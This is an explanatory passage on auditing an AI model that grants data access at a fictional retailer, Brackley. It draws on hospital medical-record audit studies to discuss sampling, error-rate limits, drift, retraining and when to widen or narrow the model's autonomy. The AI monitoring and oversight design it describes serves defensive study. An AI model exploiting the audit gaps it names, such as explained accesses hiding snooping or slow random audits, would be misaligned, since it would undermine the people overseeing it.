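If she finds two wrongful grants of sensitive data and none of ordinary data, the estimate is 2,000 × 2/1,500 + 0, or about 2.7 wrongful grants a day. Without the correction, she would apply an error rate of 2/3,000 to all 19,136 grants and get nearly 13 a day.

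This makes her estimate for ordinary data less precise. Each wrongful grant she finds there would add 11 a day to the estimated total. Even if she finds none in a sample of 1,500, there could be as many as 34 a day. Brackley may well accept that if the ordinary data is mostly store opening hours.

The company could also sample more heavily from new tables, new purposes and requests by software agents. But every kind of grant needs some chance of being selected. If Brackley stopped auditing grants of access to the opening hours table, it would never discover that someone had added staff phone numbers to it.

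### How hospitals explain accesses to medical records

The best-documented audits of data access come from hospitals. Many hospitals let staff open far more records than they need, because refusing a doctor could harm a patient and because some staff change departments every week. They record each access and look for misuse afterwards. According to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), the usual methods are to investigate complaints and monitor the records of famous patients. Both methods miss cases where an employee reads the file of a neighbour who isn't famous and never finds out.

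Fabbri and LeFevre proposed filtering out the accesses that have an obvious reason. Their software searches the hospital's databases for a chain of records that connects the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record. The appointment also explains why a nurse who works with him opened it, whereas an appointment with an unrelated doctor would not explain either access.

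The software finds common kinds of chain by itself, and an administrator approves them. Hospital records often don't show who works with whom, so the software infers this by grouping employees who open the same patients' records, giving more weight to records that few people opened. One group in the study was mostly cancer center staff. Another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training in psychiatry that week.

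The data covered one week at the University of Michigan Health System, during which 12,000 users accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. The researchers formed the groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh.

| Accesses tested | Reasons the software accepted | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | An appointment, visit or document linking the two people, or an earlier access by the same employee | 90% |
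| All, seventh day | The same, plus links through colleagues | Over 94% |
| First accesses, whole week | An appointment, visit or document linking the two people | 11% |
| First accesses, seventh day | Direct links, including laboratory tests, medicines and X-rays | 34% |
| First accesses, seventh day | Longer chains, including links through colleagues | 73% |

The 94% figure is high largely because most accesses were by employees who had opened the same record before, which the software accepted as a reason. The software explained a much smaller share of accesses when employees opened a record for the first time. In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2012) roughly doubled that share by also using patients' diagnoses.

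Even with 94% of accesses explained, up to 270,000 a week would remain unexplained. A compliance officer who spent one minute on each would need 4,500 hours. Most of these accesses are probably proper. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included nurses who help with drips all over the hospital, and the data did not record whom they had treated.

Timing causes false alarms too. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri gives the example of a doctor who writes a note 24 hours after seeing a patient. Auditing software that ran that evening would find no reason for the doctor to have opened the patient's record. Fabbri had a commercial interest in this kind of auditing, having by then founded Maize Analytics to sell it.

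### What an explained access can hide

The researchers also tested how often the software would find a reason for an improper access. They had no list of real snooping, so they paired employees and patients at random and mixed these fake accesses with the real ones. When the software used appointments, visits, documents and fairly broad groups of colleagues, about 93% of the first accesses it explained were real. After they added laboratory tests, medicines and X-rays, this fell to 66%, or about one fake access for every two real ones.

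Real snoops are harder to catch than random pairs of staff and patients because snoops look up people they know. A nurse whose colleague is a patient on her ward may appear to have several reasons to open his record. The software would also accept a doctor's appointment with a patient as a reason to read her whole file, including pages he did not need.

Accepting an earlier access as the reason for a later one is risky, because the earlier access may itself have been improper. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical employees who had improperly opened patients' records at a large academic medical center in 2018. The center warned 219 of them by email. The other 225, who received no warning, committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as the employee's first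 violation. Fabbri and LeFevre's repeat-access rule would have accepted all 313. A safer version would accept a repeat access only if the first access had its own reason.

Brackley could use the same method with complaints, project lists and on-call schedules. If an employee opens a customer's order history and that customer has no open complaint, the access would go to an auditor. But employees may be able to create the evidence themselves, for example by opening a complaint on the customer's behalf. The resigning buyer's access would also look fully explained, because he is still a buyer. Brackley should therefore keep some explained accesses in its random sample.

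### Testing the rules that flag suspicious accesses

Hospitals also use rules to flag suspicious accesses, such as an employee opening the record of a relative or co-worker. *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, 2018) notes that many hospitals relied on such rules although nobody had tested them empirically.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) reports a test of auditing rules on 8 million accesses from one week. Five simple reasons explained 16% to 43% of the accesses that the rules treated as high-risk. An officer could at least review those accesses last.

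These figures do not show how often the rules were right. A flagged access that appears to have a good reason can still be snooping, and many of the unexplained ones may be proper work that nobody recorded. To find out, an officer would have to investigate a random sample of flagged accesses and a sample of accesses that no rule flagged. Without the second sample, the selective-labels problem would recur.

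### Why newer detectors are hard to judge

Several recent studies use machine learning to spot unusual behaviour in hospital logs, and some report excellent scores. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the data was entirely synthetic. The researchers generated 2,000 log entries for 50 fictitious users, then expanded the set to 10,500.

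The researchers also created the suspicious entries themselves, mainly by giving users an unusual department or an abnormally large number of records. The score shows that the model can find such entries. A nurse who looks up the record of one neighbour on her own ward would fit neither pattern.

Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 sessions, 99 of them improper. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of the sessions they flagged were improper. That implies around 17 false alarms among the 401 proper sessions, or roughly 4%. The same rates at Brackley would produce more than 800 false alarms a day for ten wrongful grants, because improper requests are much rarer there.

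Hoang explains that hospitals can rarely share real logs because of privacy and liability. *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* likewise used generated data because real access data was scarce, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* used simulated logs.

Real logs solve only part of the problem. *White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector. The HEIR solution* (2023) describes a model trained on about 2.5 million anonymized records from one hospital, covering 20 months. Those records show who did what and on which case, but not whether they should have. To calculate an error rate, someone still has to investigate a sample of accesses. Brackley has an advantage because its auditors can read its logs without having to share them.

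### Tracing an error and finding others like it

Suppose an auditor finds that the product team has been using customer call recordings to train its telephone program, and that the model approved this because it did not distinguish between training staff and training software.

Brackley should first end the access and use the log to find out what the team copied. If the team has already trained a program on the recordings, it may have to delete the program as well. The company also has to work out whether it must tell the customers or a regulator.

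An engineer can then look for the cause by rerunning the request and changing one thing at a time. If correcting a personnel record changes the decision, the data was wrong, as with the resigning buyer. If the data was right and the policy as written allows the request, the policy is wrong. If both were right, the model misread something. In this case the policy's author should replace "training" with "training staff".

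This works only if Brackley saved the request, the policy, the personnel record and the model version as they were on the day of the decision. The engineer should also run the request several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same input.

One error in a random sample usually means that there are many more. An auditor who checks 36 of 19,136 grants a day sees about one in 530, so one wrongful grant in her sample suggests that the model has made hundreds since the audit began. These errors may not all have the same cause. Brackley can search past decisions for the same table, the same policy sentence and similar wording, then have people check the matches. It should not search only for the reason the model gave, because that may not be what led to the decision.

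Experts' rulings can also become policy. If the owner of the call recordings refuses ten requests to train software on them, for the same reason each time, she can make that reason a hard rule and stop reading such requests. But experts can repeat a wrong ruling, as Brackley's payroll team did when it approved every store manager's request for years. Someone outside the team that made the rulings should approve the new rule, and engineers should test it against existing permissions before they use it.

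### Changing the decisions of a trained model

An administrator can edit a written rule about call recordings, but a neural network trained on past decisions contains no such rule to edit. Nobi and colleagues, who developed the Deep Learning Based Access Control system, studied this problem in 2022.

Engineers can try to fix the network's mistakes by training it further on corrected examples. This changes the internal numbers that also produce its other decisions, so a correction for call recordings could affect decisions about supplier prices. Engineers can reduce this risk by mixing in old examples whose answers should stay the same.

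Researchers later turned to language models, which are easier to correct because they can read the current policy with each request. Brackley can add a sentence to the policy that bars anyone from using call recordings to train software, but the model might apply it too broadly and start refusing requests to use the recordings to train staff.

Engineers should therefore rerun a fixed set of past requests after every change to the system, much as Meta does every day. The set should consist of requests whose decisions auditors have confirmed, since earlier approvals may have been careless. It should also include requests that resemble the corrected one but have the opposite answer, such as a request for access to train new call center staff.

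### When to let the model decide more or less

Brackley should decide in advance which audit results would change what the model may decide alone. Hoang's readiness checklist for hospitals includes triggers for escalation and retraining, but Hoang derived it from earlier literature and did not test it in a working hospital.

Given Brackley's costs, the limit for automatic approval was a wrongful-grant rate of 0.15%. Showing that a model meets this limit takes about 2,000 checks without an error. A model with a true rate of 0.02% would pass that test about two times in three.

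Brackley must not keep repeating the test until the model passes. A model whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12. The auditor should count every grant she has checked since the last change to the system, including those from samples in which she found errors.

The evidence also has to come from the kind of request the model would start deciding. Good results on requests for opening hours do not justify letting it decide requests for purchase histories. While people still decide the purchase history requests, Brackley can run the model on the same requests without showing reviewers its answers, then compare its decisions with theirs. Auditors should investigate the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, since the model and the reviewer may have made the same mistake.

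Brackley should need less proof to restrict the model than to give it more freedom. If the error rate is at the 0.15% limit, a sample of 500 grants contains 0.75 wrongful ones on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time. Three errors in 500 would be a good reason to have people confirm these grants until engineers fix the cause. Two would justify an investigation. For payroll data, a single wrongful grant should be enough.

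If Brackley moves 1,000 requests a day from the model to human reviewers, it immediately needs 28 more reviewers. It could keep a few trained staff in reserve and offer requesters masked data or short-term access until the reviewers catch up.

### Noticing when the error rate changes

An audit measures the error rate of past decisions, and that rate can change suddenly when Brackley creates new tables, reorganizes its teams or installs a new version of the model. Fabbri and LeFevre observed one form of this drift in a week of data. Most of the reasons for opening a record stayed the same throughout the week, but groups of colleagues needed regular updates because medical students moved between departments. The data covered too short a period to show what happens over a year.

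Random audits are slow to detect sudden changes. If the number of wrongful unreviewed grants rose from four a day to 40, an auditor who checked 36 unreviewed grants a day would need about 13 working days, on average, to find one. By then the model would have made more than 500 wrongful grants.

Brackley can spot some changes much faster without checking any decisions. If grants of call recordings jump from five a day to 50, or hundreds of requests suddenly contain the phrase "urgent customer issue", software can alert someone the same day, who can then audit a sample of those requests. Such counts can't reveal a change that leaves the number of grants the same, so they don't replace the random sample.

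After any large change, the auditor should also stop relying on her older results. If she averaged 2,500 checks of the old model with 500 of the new one, she could miss a serious problem with the new model.

### What an audit cannot undo

One could object that audits come too late to prevent some harm. An employee who has read his former partner's order history will still remember it after Brackley removes his access, and a company can't take back data that someone has already posted online.

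This is a good reason not to rely on audits alone, but a prompt response can still prevent further harm. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the medical center sent its warnings on the night of the improper access. Of the 219 employees who were warned, 4 (2%) improperly opened a record again during the seven-month trial, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who received no warning.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. One author works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to medical records. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but also reports that the center chose the warned employees at random, and its methods section describes a test of hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. The trial also counted only violations that the monitoring system flagged, so some warned employees may have found ways to avoid detection. Still, the difference is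 large, and the center later confirmed every violation it counted.

The warnings probably worked partly because they came quickly. Of the 326 further violations by unwarned employees, 88 happened within ten days of the employee's first. An audit a month after the first violation would have been too late to prevent those 88.

Even an audit done promptly does not help if a software agent has already copied the payroll file to another company. Brackley should therefore keep requiring a person to decide such requests before it grants access, even if its audits have found no errors in years.
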